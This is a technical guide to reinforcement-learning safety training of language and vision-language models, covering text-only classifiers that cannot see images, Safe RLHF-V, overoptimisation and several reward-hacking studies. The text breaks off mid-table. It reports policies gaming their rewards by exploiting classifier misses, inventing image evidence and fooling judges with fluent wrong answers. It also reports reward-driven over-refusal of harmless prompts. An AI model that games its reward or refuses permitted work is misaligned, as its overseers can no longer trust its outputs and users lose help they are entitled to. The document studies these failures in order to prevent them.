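The learning rate comes early because it affects everything below it. In Lian's PPO runs, a higher rate reached good accuracy sooner but with larger swings, while 0.000001 was steadier. Su and colleagues' analysis supports giving the value model a higher learning rate than the policy. Their bound includes a term for how the two networks amplify each other's errors. This term shrinks with the square of the ratio of the value model's learning rate to the policy's, and it vanishes at $\lambda = 1$.

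Training can start without an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying unpredictable. In Lian's PPO runs, the bonus increased clipping and divergence and lowered accuracy.

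## Vision-language models: what changes and what the classifier cannot see

The PPO update is almost the same for a vision-language model (VLM) as for a language model, but the classifier now has to score answers that depend on an image, and most safety classifiers accept only text.

### Three parts, and which of them to train

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language backbone, an ordinary language model, takes the converted vectors and the user's text as input and generates the answer. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in many safety studies, combines a 24-layer encoder called CLIP with a 32-layer backbone called Vicuna.

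In reinforcement learning, the state is the information a policy has when it chooses its next action. For a VLM, that now includes the image $i$, so the probability ratio becomes

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid i, x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid i, x, y_{<t})}$$

$y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The advantages, the clip and the KL penalty work as before, as long as the reference model and the value model also receive the image. If the reference model ran without the image, the KL penalty would discourage the policy from describing what is in it.

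Developers usually freeze the encoder and train the backbone, often by training only the small matrices that LoRA adds. If they freeze the projector as well, they can compute each image's vectors once and pass them to the policy, the reference model and the value model. But with the encoder frozen, training can't recover visual details that the encoder leaves out. For example, if the encoder's output doesn't indicate that the ice on a pond is thin, the backbone can't learn to detect this from the image, whatever the reward.

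The evidence on whether to train the projector is thin. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 on 30,000 samples, with the projector either trained or frozen. With PPO, average attack success on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful questions with images, was 0.74% with projector training and 0.89% without. The published percentages imply 672 questions, so the gap is one answer. The gap was larger with DPO, at 0.60% with projector training and 1.64% without. GPT-4V also compared the PPO models' answers with the original model's, using a harm score where 50 means no improvement and lower is better. The score was 10.9 with projector training and 19.3 without. These results favour training the projector if memory allows, but the reference model then needs its own copy of the original projector.

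### The same words beside two photographs

Suppose a user uploads a photo and asks, "Can we walk across?" The policy replies, "Yes, go ahead." The reply is safe if the photo shows a sturdy footbridge, but someone could drown if it shows a half-thawed pond. A text classifier receives the same words in both cases, so it must return the same score, however good it is.

The formula for the ideal policy makes the consequence exact. For two responses $a$ and $b$,

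$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid i,x)}{\pi^*(b\mid i,x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid i,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid i,x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

The reference model's odds depend on the image but the exponential does not, so training multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the image is.

Suppose half the training photos show the bridge and half show the pond. A calibrated text classifier can at best give "Yes, go ahead" a 50% chance of being safe. It gives "No, stay off" 100%, because that answer is safe beside either photo. The table shows how often the ideal policy would say yes if the score is $\log p$. The last column assumes a classifier that reads the image and gives "Yes" a 100% chance of being safe beside the bridge and 1% beside the pond.

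| Photo | Before training | Text-only, $\beta = 1$ | Text-only, $\beta = 0.1$ | Image-reading, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 80% | 67% | 0.4% | 80% |
| Pond | 50% | 33% | 0.1% | 1% |

A small $\beta$ removes the useful answer along with the dangerous one. More training data for the classifier wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in its input.

A longer reply may hint at what the photo shows, as in "Yes, the footbridge looks solid." But the policy can write "footbridge" even when the photo shows a pond instead. A text-only reward would encourage this, since the sentence scores well with either photo.

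Many VLMs can answer with a point or a box that marks a place in the image, which software or a robot may then act on. The coordinates mean nothing without the image, so a text classifier that receives them has almost nothing to judge. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, gave five models the same harmful requests in two forms, one asking for text and one asking for a location. The models refused the location requests less often, by an average of 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the type of harm.

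They addressed this with supervised fine-tuning, keeping the encoder and projector frozen. Training on examples of refusing location requests raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate for such requests on one test from 9.7% to 96.5%. Training with safety examples only in text form instead lowered it to 1.8%. PPO may generalise differently, but there is little reason to expect safe coordinates from a run that samples only text answers.

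How much an image adds to the danger of a prompt varies by dataset. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, put harmful prompts to two models with and without their images and had GPT-4o judge the answers. These are the attack success rates:

| Test set | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text alone | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with image | Qwen2-VL-7B, text alone | Qwen2-VL-7B, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 21.3% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
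| MM-SafetyBench | 4.1% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| BeaverTails-V | 34.9% | 56.5% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

The image raised attack success every time, but the increases don't measure how often a text classifier would miss harmful output. That's because an image can also make a model more willing to answer a request whose wording is plainly harmful, and a text classifier could still catch that answer.

### Why the training prompts need images

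In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that making the backbone safe on text before adding vision doesn't avoid the problem, because the safety doesn't last. They turned the safety-tuned Llama 2 Chat into a VLM, using training data from which they had filtered unsafe text and images. Attack success on text-only prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%.

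Text-only safety training after the adaptation didn't carry over to images either. The researchers applied DPO to another VLM, built on the Tulu 2 language model, with two sets of safety preferences:

| Training data | Attacks by text | Attacks with images | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Text preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Image-and-text preferences (SPA-VL) | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

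The two datasets differ in more than the presence of images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of images. Still, a drop from 95.4% to 90.8% is a poor result for safety training. The last column shows that the training that produced the better result also made the model refuse nearly three times as many harmless questions as before.

That price matters for reading the early PPO results. Zhang and colleagues built SPA-VL as a set of about 100,000 comparisons between answers to questions about images, and used it to train LLaVA-1.5 with both PPO and DPO. Average attack success on MM-SafetyBench started at 20.5% and fell as the training set grew:

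| Training samples | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 5,000 | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 90,000 | 0.45% | 1.5% |

DPO learned faster from small datasets, but PPO had roughly caught up by 30,000 samples. With the full training set, PPO scored 71.0 on the dataset's own helpfulness test and DPO scored 50.6. However, PPO's helpfulness score was erratic across dataset sizes, falling from 67.6 at 10,000 samples to 52.1 at 30,000, so the final gap may partly be chance. Attack rates were near zero, but Lee and colleagues' refusal figures suggest that part of the improvement from this dataset may come from indiscriminate caution.

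### A PPO run with a text-only reward model

*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani et al., ICML 2025) describes a PPO run on LLaVA-1.5 in enough detail to serve as a worked example. Every training prompt paired a harmless image with a harmful text request. The policy received both, but the reward model, a version of GPT-2, received only the request and the response. It was trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between text answers.

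| Component or setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Encoder and projector | Frozen |
| Backbone | LoRA with rank 8, scaling 16 and dropout 0.05 |
| Value model | A linear layer on top of the policy |
| KL coefficient | Starts at 0.2, then adapts towards a target divergence |
| Target divergence | Between 0.1 and 10 |
| Passes over each mini-batch | 20 to 30 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.1 |
| Hardware | Two to four GPUs with 24 gigabytes each |

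The number of passes and dropout both need care. TRL defaults to four passes, and Çağatan and colleagues' GRPO runs mostly collapsed by 16. The small LoRA matrices and the adaptive KL penalty may have kept this run stable, but its number of passes shouldn't be copied without watching the clip fraction. Dropout should be off, as in Huang and colleagues' runs. The value loss weight mattered less, since values from 0.1 to 0.2 gave similar results.

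With Llama Guard as judge, average attack success fell on all three test sets:

| Test set | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful requests, each with ten photos | 64.6% | 38.0% |
| Unused requests from the training collection | 50.6% | 10.5% |
| AdvBench requests with everyday photos | 62.7% | 42.4% |

The researchers trained and tested the backbone on features from individual encoder layers, and these figures average over those layers, so they don't describe LLaVA-1.5 in its usual configuration. The training helped much more on requests from the collection it used than on requests from elsewhere.

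Bachu and colleagues also had three volunteers rate 200 responses without knowing which model had written each one. On the first test set, the volunteers judged 50% of responses harmful before training and 17% after. Accuracy on VQA-v2, a test of ordinary questions about images, fell from 48.7% to 48.2%, and the refusal rate on 150 safe XSTest prompts paired with unrelated photos fell from 4.7% to 4.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same collection reduced attack success on the first test set only to 55.1%.

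So a reward model that never received an image made a VLM noticeably safer without making it refuse more. This was possible because the photos were harmless and unrelated to the requests. All the harm was in text the reward model could read, the opposite of the bridge and pond examples.

The text scorers still made mistakes. The GPT-2 model gave a slightly positive score, 0.17, to a one-sentence offer to help with a dangerous request, which Llama Guard flagged. Perspective API gave a toxicity score of 42 to a polite refusal that repeated the user's wording, and 1.7 to a bare "I'm sorry". If a classifier that scored refusals this way supplied the reward, PPO would favour refusals without an explanation.

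### Safe RLHF-V and its budget bound

Ji and colleagues adapted Safe RLHF's constrained objective to images. Their reward model for helpfulness and their cost model for harm both start from LLaVA-1.5-7B, so both can read the picture. Writing $x$ for the image and prompt together, the aim is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0$$

As in the text version, training limits only the average cost, by adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. In their experiments with images, this update sometimes made the model collapse. They therefore added a budget bound, which is a ceiling $\nu_{\max}$ on the multiplier:

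$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b),\; 0,\; \nu_{\max}\big)$$

Here $J_C$ is the average cost, $b$ is the limit on it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The combined advantage in Safe RLHF gives helpfulness a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$. Without a ceiling on $\lambda$, a long violation of the limit can nearly erase the helpfulness signal, since its weight is only a hundredth at $\lambda = 99$. A ceiling of 4 would keep the weight at a fifth or more.

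In the published run, $\lambda$ rose quickly to its ceiling and stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then oscillated and fell to zero. Training also included a supervised loss on ordinary image instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. The paper's appendix gives Safe RLHF's original update of $\ln\lambda$, which has no ceiling, so anyone reusing the method should check which version the code runs.

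Fixed multipliers did badly on Qwen2-VL-7B. Their results depended heavily on the chosen value, and the worst runs produced gibberish. With the adaptive multiplier, the trained model won about 70% of comparisons on both safety and helpfulness, whatever the multiplier's starting value.

The cost model was harder to train than the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time, but the cost model did so only 55% of the time, little better than chance. With 15,000 comparisons, the cost model reached 79%. A developer who wants to train a scorer that reads images should plan to collect at least 15,000 safety comparisons.

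The paper also trained ordinary PPO policies on a single goal. The figures below show the share of comparisons each policy won against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o, so 50% means no change.

| Model, test set and goal | PPO, safety reward only | Safe RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, BeaverTails-V, safety | 95.7% | 57.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, SPA-VL, safety | 94.7% | 62.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard, helpfulness | 58.5% | 79.3% |
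| LLaVA-1.6, BeaverTails-V, safety | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, MM-SafetyBench, helpfulness | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, MM-SafetyBench, safety | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, SPA-VL, helpfulness | 45.6% | 62.6% |

Ji and colleagues write that their method surpasses standard training in safety, but on LLaVA-1.5 plain PPO was far safer. The constraint did improve helpfulness, but the judge was instructed to rate helpfulness without regard to harm, so a more complete answer to a dangerous request would count as more helpful. These win rates therefore don't measure how well the model answers innocent questions.

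### Over-refusal and invented evidence

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed study of how image-related rewards go wrong. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using GRPO with $\beta = 0.04$ and eight responses per prompt. Their rewards were hand-written rules rather than learned classifiers, so the errors in them are easy to inspect.

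The outcome-only reward checks for phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with the prompt's label:

| Prompt | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Suppose the policy can't distinguish a risky prompt from a benign one and assigns probability $q$ to the prompt being risky. Refusing has an expected reward of $3q - 1.5(1-q)$, and answering has the negative of that, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above one third. Risky prompts made up 36% of the basic training set, so a model that ignored its input would do best by refusing everything.

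A length penalty of 0.01 per word further favors refusing. If an answer takes 150 words and a refusal takes ten, refusing has the higher expected reward once $q$ exceeds 18%.

The answer-aware reward weakens the refusal scores, removes the bonus for refusing ambiguous prompts, and adds a term for matching a reference answer. This term is $3\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, so it equals 1.5 when the response contains a quarter of them.

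The evidence-aware reward keeps those terms and adds two that use a list of objects and actions visible in the image. A large VLM compiled these lists before training, with about 19 items per image. The first new term adds $0.75\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the share of the list that the response mentions. The second subtracts $1.6\,n$, where $n$ is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the reference nor the list. Mentioning five of 19 items adds about 0.38 to the reward, whether or not they are relevant to the answer.

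To measure reward hacking, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, compared each response with the image, the label and the reference. It flagged needless refusals, stock phrases and answers that ignored the question. The table gives the share of flagged responses on unambiguous prompts:

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
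| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

A better reward and a larger model both reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. With the outcome-only reward, the 32B model's answers got worse on 54.9% of prompts after reinforcement learning. With the answer-aware reward, its answers still got worse on 26.4% of prompts, even though they improved slightly on average.

Adding ambiguous prompts made hacking more common. The 2B model's rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward. The first increase is unsurprising because the outcome-only rule favours refusing those prompts, while the reference answers them with a short safety note. The second is harder to explain because the answer-aware rule no longer favours refusing.

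The evidence term seems to have increased hacking rather than reduced it. Hacking was slightly more common with the term at all four sizes, which Yao and colleagues attribute to policies that mention objects without using them in their reasoning. However, the test set had only 320 prompts, so each gap is about one standard error, and the agreement across sizes is suggestive but not conclusive.

Their most useful idea is to ask where the reward gains fall. The newly rewarded failure rate counts hacked responses only among prompts where the trained model outscores the model it started from:

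$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \,\big|\, r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{start}})\big)$$

Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacked. If the reward rose on 60 prompts and 30 of those responses are hacked, the hacking rate among them is 50%, compared with 40% overall. The reward gains are then concentrated on hacked responses. Yao and colleagues found this pattern with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, in their smallest and largest models.

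They conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The measure alone can't establish that, because the starting model's response to the same prompt may already have been a failure. A more direct measure would count the prompts where the starting model's response was acceptable and the fine-tuned model's isn't. Both measures are easy to compute with a frozen classifier, given a second judge that can read the images.

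The study also found invented evidence. In one example, a policy answered a chart question correctly but supported the answer with details that weren't in the chart. When a reward for chart questions checked only the format of the response, the average reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy grew 1.1-fold. Text-only safety classifiers can't catch these errors either, because a confident description of the wrong picture reads just like a correct one.

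*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found over-refusal in multimodal reasoning models after safety training. Standard benchmarks largely missed it, as they did in the Qwen Team's experiment.

For a separate comparison of algorithms, Yao and colleagues built a reward that was wrong on purpose. It paid 5 for one exact refusal sentence, 1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. These are the resulting hacking rates:

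| Algorithm | 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes | 48–53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

The study recommends GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But RLOO also reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so the ranking may largely reflect how strongly each algorithm optimised the reward. If one response in a group of eight earns 5 and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both used the same KL coefficient, so the penalty probably restrained RLOO less. With a reliable reward, the faster algorithm would be better. The study didn't test PPO.

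### Captions, image-reading guards and VLM judges

The simplest way to give a text classifier information about the image is to add a caption to its input. A frozen captioning model can write the captions before training, with one call per prompt. It should also receive the user's question, because a caption like "A winter walk by the water" describes the pond fairly but leaves out the one detail that matters. Captions also change the classifier's input format, so the accuracy tests need to be repeated with captions included.

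Letting the policy write its own captions is riskier. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with GRPO and adds a check. The policy writes a caption and then an answer. A frozen text-only model answers the same question from the caption alone, and the caption earns a reward only if both answers agree on whether the situation is safe. A second score rewards detail.

Average scores on five safety tests rose by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four models, while performance on visual tasks held up. The baseline was the same model writing captions without the training. For the two chat-tuned models, captioning alone had lowered the safety score by about seven and nine points, so part of their gain may be recovery of that loss.

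The judges in this setup don't receive the image. If the policy captions the pond as a footbridge, the frozen model and the policy will both output "yes", so their answers will match despite the error. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their caption score measures coverage, not accuracy. Captions written by a separate frozen model can also be wrong, but PPO can't train that model to make errors that raise the reward.

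Even accurate captions lose detail. Before any training, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 56.4 on six visual tests when it answered directly. A text-only model answering from its captions averaged 46.6, although some of that gap may come from using a different model.

An image-reading guard avoids captions altogether, if it is accurate enough. Ji and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision on BeaverTails-V against two versions of their own guard, Beaver-Guard-V:

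| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Beaver-Guard-V, two labels | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Beaver-Guard-V, severity levels | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The last column matters most for PPO. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, the column shows how much more reward a safe response earns, on average, than a harmful one. With Meta's guard, a safe response passes 29% of the time and a harmful one 16%, so the training signal is weak. A refusal that reliably passed would earn more than almost any attempt at an answer. If 10% of responses were harmful, only 12% of the guard's flags would be correct.

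Beaver-Guard-V had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same project as the test. A difference in harm policies could explain some of the false alarms from Meta's guard, which may also react to a harmful prompt or image when the response is fine. Either way, it would be unwise to use an image-reading guard without at least measuring the same three numbers on the policy's own responses.

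A general VLM judge is the most flexible option and usually the most expensive. For chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with Qwen3-VL-235B, which rated whether each response's claims matched the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, whereas the word list had raised it on safety questions. Both the task and the verifier changed, although they present this as a test of the verifier alone, and the same model served as both training judge and evaluator. The result is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown in a controlled comparison that a VLM judge works better than a word list on safety questions.

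The setup stored every judgement for reuse and ran up to eight calls to the judge at once, which kept training about as fast as with the word list. The judge was instructed not to count a stock refusal with a few object names as evidence of having understood the picture. The setup didn't send refusals to the judge and scored them zero on this term.

A good text classifier takes the least compute, and it is enough when the harmful request is in plain text and the accompanying photo is incidental. When the harmful content is in the image, frozen, question-aware captions are a sensible first attempt, and an image-reading guard is the alternative if it passes the test above. A judge is easier to justify when the harm depends on fine visual detail or on coordinates.

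A few hundred matched pairs like the bridge and the pond will help in choosing a replacement for the text-only classifier. Each pair has one question, one response and two images, one of which makes the response unsafe. A text-only classifier gives both versions exactly the same score. A replacement should score the safe version clearly higher on most pairs. On the pairs where it doesn't, PPO will reward the wrong answer.

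## How the policy exploits the classifier's errors

The policy can learn reward hacking, which here means gaining reward through the classifier's errors, without planning to. If it occasionally writes a harmful response that the classifier labels safe, PPO reinforces it like any other rewarded response.

### What happens to a missed response

In the earlier example, the classifier caught the only harmful answer. Suppose the policy can instead write two harmful answers, and the classifier passes the rarer one. With the probability $p$ as the score and $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{20p}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

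| Response | Reference probability | $p$ | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught | 0.49 | 0.02 | Below 0.0001 |
| Harmful, missed | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.026 |
| Safe, helpful answer | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Total harm falls from 50% to 2.6%, so almost any overall safety measure would improve. But the missed response is now 2.6 times as likely as before, and it accounts for practically all the remaining harm. Most of its rise comes from suppressing the caught response, which frees almost half of the probability and would be enough to lift the missed response to 2.0%. The rest comes from the missed response scoring higher than the helpful one.

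A stronger KL penalty doesn't solve this. At $\beta = 0.24$, the response the classifier misses still makes up 2.2% of the output, and the one it catches reappears at 2.0%. A rule against refusing doesn't solve it either, because without refusals the missed response would make up 12% of the output at $\beta = 0.05$.

But a real network generalises across responses. Harmful responses that the classifier misses often resemble those it catches, so training against the caught ones may suppress both. Experiments are needed to determine whether missed harm rises or falls in a real training run.

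### The overoptimisation curve

In OpenAI's classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against learned reward models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and PPO maximised the output of one of these. At first the true reward rose along with the smaller model's score, but later it fell while that score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

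With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this formula fitted the true reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects how much training helps at first, and $b$ how quickly the benefit wears off. The gain peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and falls to zero at $\ln d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.4, the policy would be at its best at a KL divergence of about 20 and no better than before fine-tuning at about 148.

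Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before its true reward fell. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The true reward of a policy with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of the smaller policy. A KL penalty again had much the same effect as stopping training early.

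Gao and colleagues also describe the mildest form of the problem. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true quality, 80% of any gain in score is true quality and 20% is noise. The true quality then never falls, however hard the policy optimises, so the falls in their experiments must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or a score that stops tracking quality in unusual text.

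How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much data trained the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 13.8. A hundred times the data thus supports only 1.5 times the divergence and 1.2 times the gain. The rule fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, but these used best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, and direct reweighting of the reference model's responses. PPO spends far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, as Gao and colleagues found, so nobody should read a PPO budget straight off the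 formula. The slow growth with data is probably the more useful part. Labelling a few thousand more examples won't make a classifier safe to optimise without limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The usual defence against a flawed reward is the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this defence can fail completely. The failure requires heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare, but the frequency of errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of their size.

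Suppose that one response in 100,000 has a mistaken reward of 1,000. A policy that produces it once in every 100 responses raises its average reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.06. If one response in ten billion has a mistaken reward of a million, producing it once in every 100,000 responses brings the same gain at a divergence of about 0.0001. With still rarer responses and larger errors, a policy can make its average reward arbitrarily high and its KL penalty arbitrarily small, even though almost all its responses stay the same and it is no better than the model it started from.

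This objection doesn't apply when the reward is a probability, because no error can add more than 1 to the reward. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can rise by at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. A divergence of 0.06 can therefore add at most 0.17 to the average probability, and a divergence of 0.0001 at most 0.007. The objection also doesn't apply to the pass-or-fail verdict or to $\log p$, which can't exceed 0. It does apply to the logit and to a reward that adds an unbounded helpfulness rating to a bounded safety score.

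A bounded score prevents the policy from finding a single miss with an enormous reward, but the policy can still write ordinary misses more often. In the worked example, the score was bounded and the missed response still became 2.6 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty leads to good outcomes when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. A safety classifier's misses tend to cluster by subject and style.

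The two reward models tested seemed to have light tails. For responses sampled from a chat model, the rewards from a seven-billion-parameter reward model were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found little to exploit: a policy that produced the highest-scoring text found 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in reward at a divergence of about 13. These results are stronger evidence about the two models tested than about later ones.

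### Judge accuracy and the depth of hacking

When a task has known answers, researchers can count how often a policy fools its scorer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a frozen language model that was given the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and output a probability that the solution was right.

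The table covers the smaller policy. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold to initially accept 80% of correct answers. The last column gives the policy's accuracy at step 150 on problems outside the training set. This accuracy started at 33%.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Final accuracy |
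|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The policy tended to hack a judge less deeply when the judge started with a higher AUC. Across all 12 pairs of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the policy hacked the larger judge less deeply, but size alone was a poor predictor, since the three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

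None of the 12 pairs produced a clear gain in accuracy. When Wang rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its failure to clearly improve in those pairs was due to the judges. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve under that reward either, so its flat results are weaker evidence against the judges than its drops in accuracy.

Under the 3B Qwen judge, the training logs showed the larger policy's sampled answers becoming 23 points more accurate within 50 steps. When the policy always chose its most probable token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The policy had mainly become more consistent. In a safety run, a developer who measured only rollouts sampled during training could mistake the same change for an improvement in safety.

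The wrong answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A developer can't spot such errors by looking for odd wording. A Llama model also accepted some of the wrong answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges, but few of those that had fooled the weakest.

These experiments covered one task, with two to four runs per pair. Wang limits the result to general models used as judges, and cites other research in which accurate verifiers were still hacked, especially after fine-tuning. A high AUC is a good reason to prefer one guard model over another, but because guard models are fine-tuned, the chosen guard still needs to be checked for hacking.

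### The Jev study

The most direct evidence on safety classifiers comes from *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a commercial judge that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with only a probability. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using LoRA and a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Of the 12,000 prompts in the pool, 40% were harmful, 30% were harmless but looked risky, and 30% were general requests.

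On harmful prompts, the basic reward was Jev's probability that the response was harmless. On the others it was Jev's probability that the response was not a refusal. Five more conditions changed one part of this design:

| Condition | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0/1 verdict | On harmful prompts, 1 if Jev gave harm a probability below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Delegation | GPT-4o mini judged the responses to harmful prompts on which Jev was unsure |
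| LLM verdict | GPT-4o mini judged all responses to harmful prompts |
| Helpfulness | Other prompts also earned a helpfulness score |
| WildGuard | WildGuard replaced Jev |

Two other judges, Qwen3Guard-8B and gpt-oss-120b, rated the rollouts for measurement only. A response counted as a confident miss if one of them classified it as harmful and the training judge passed it with high confidence. For Jev, high confidence meant at least 93%, a threshold fixed before training.

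### Concentration and escape

Lee and colleagues measured confident misses as a fraction of all harmful responses (the share) and as a fraction of all responses to harmful prompts (the amount). The amount measures how much undetected harm the policy produces.

The share and the amount of undetected harm can move in opposite directions. In the main Llama run, Qwen3Guard classified 103 of every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts as unsafe during the first 50 steps, and Jev had confidently passed about 15 of them. In the second half of training, Qwen3Guard classified 30 per 1,000 as unsafe, of which Jev had confidently passed about 5. The share of harm that Jev passed rose from 14% to 18%, but the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses. Both detected and undetected harm became rarer, but detected harm fell faster. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. They call it escape when the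 amount of undetected harm rises significantly.

By that standard the worked example shows escape, since its missed response went from 1% to 2.6%. But the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 real runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and seven of the falls were statistically significant. The 11 runs cover both policies and include the runs with a helpfulness term and three runs with other training settings. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in ten of the 11.

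The next table gives the results for Llama, with two runs per condition. It shows passed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, for the first 50 steps and then for steps 150–299. HarmBench is the attack success rate on 300 harmful requests, as judged by the benchmark's own classifier. This rate was 28.7% before training.

| Condition | Passed harm, run 1 | Passed harm, run 2 | HarmBench after training |
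|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
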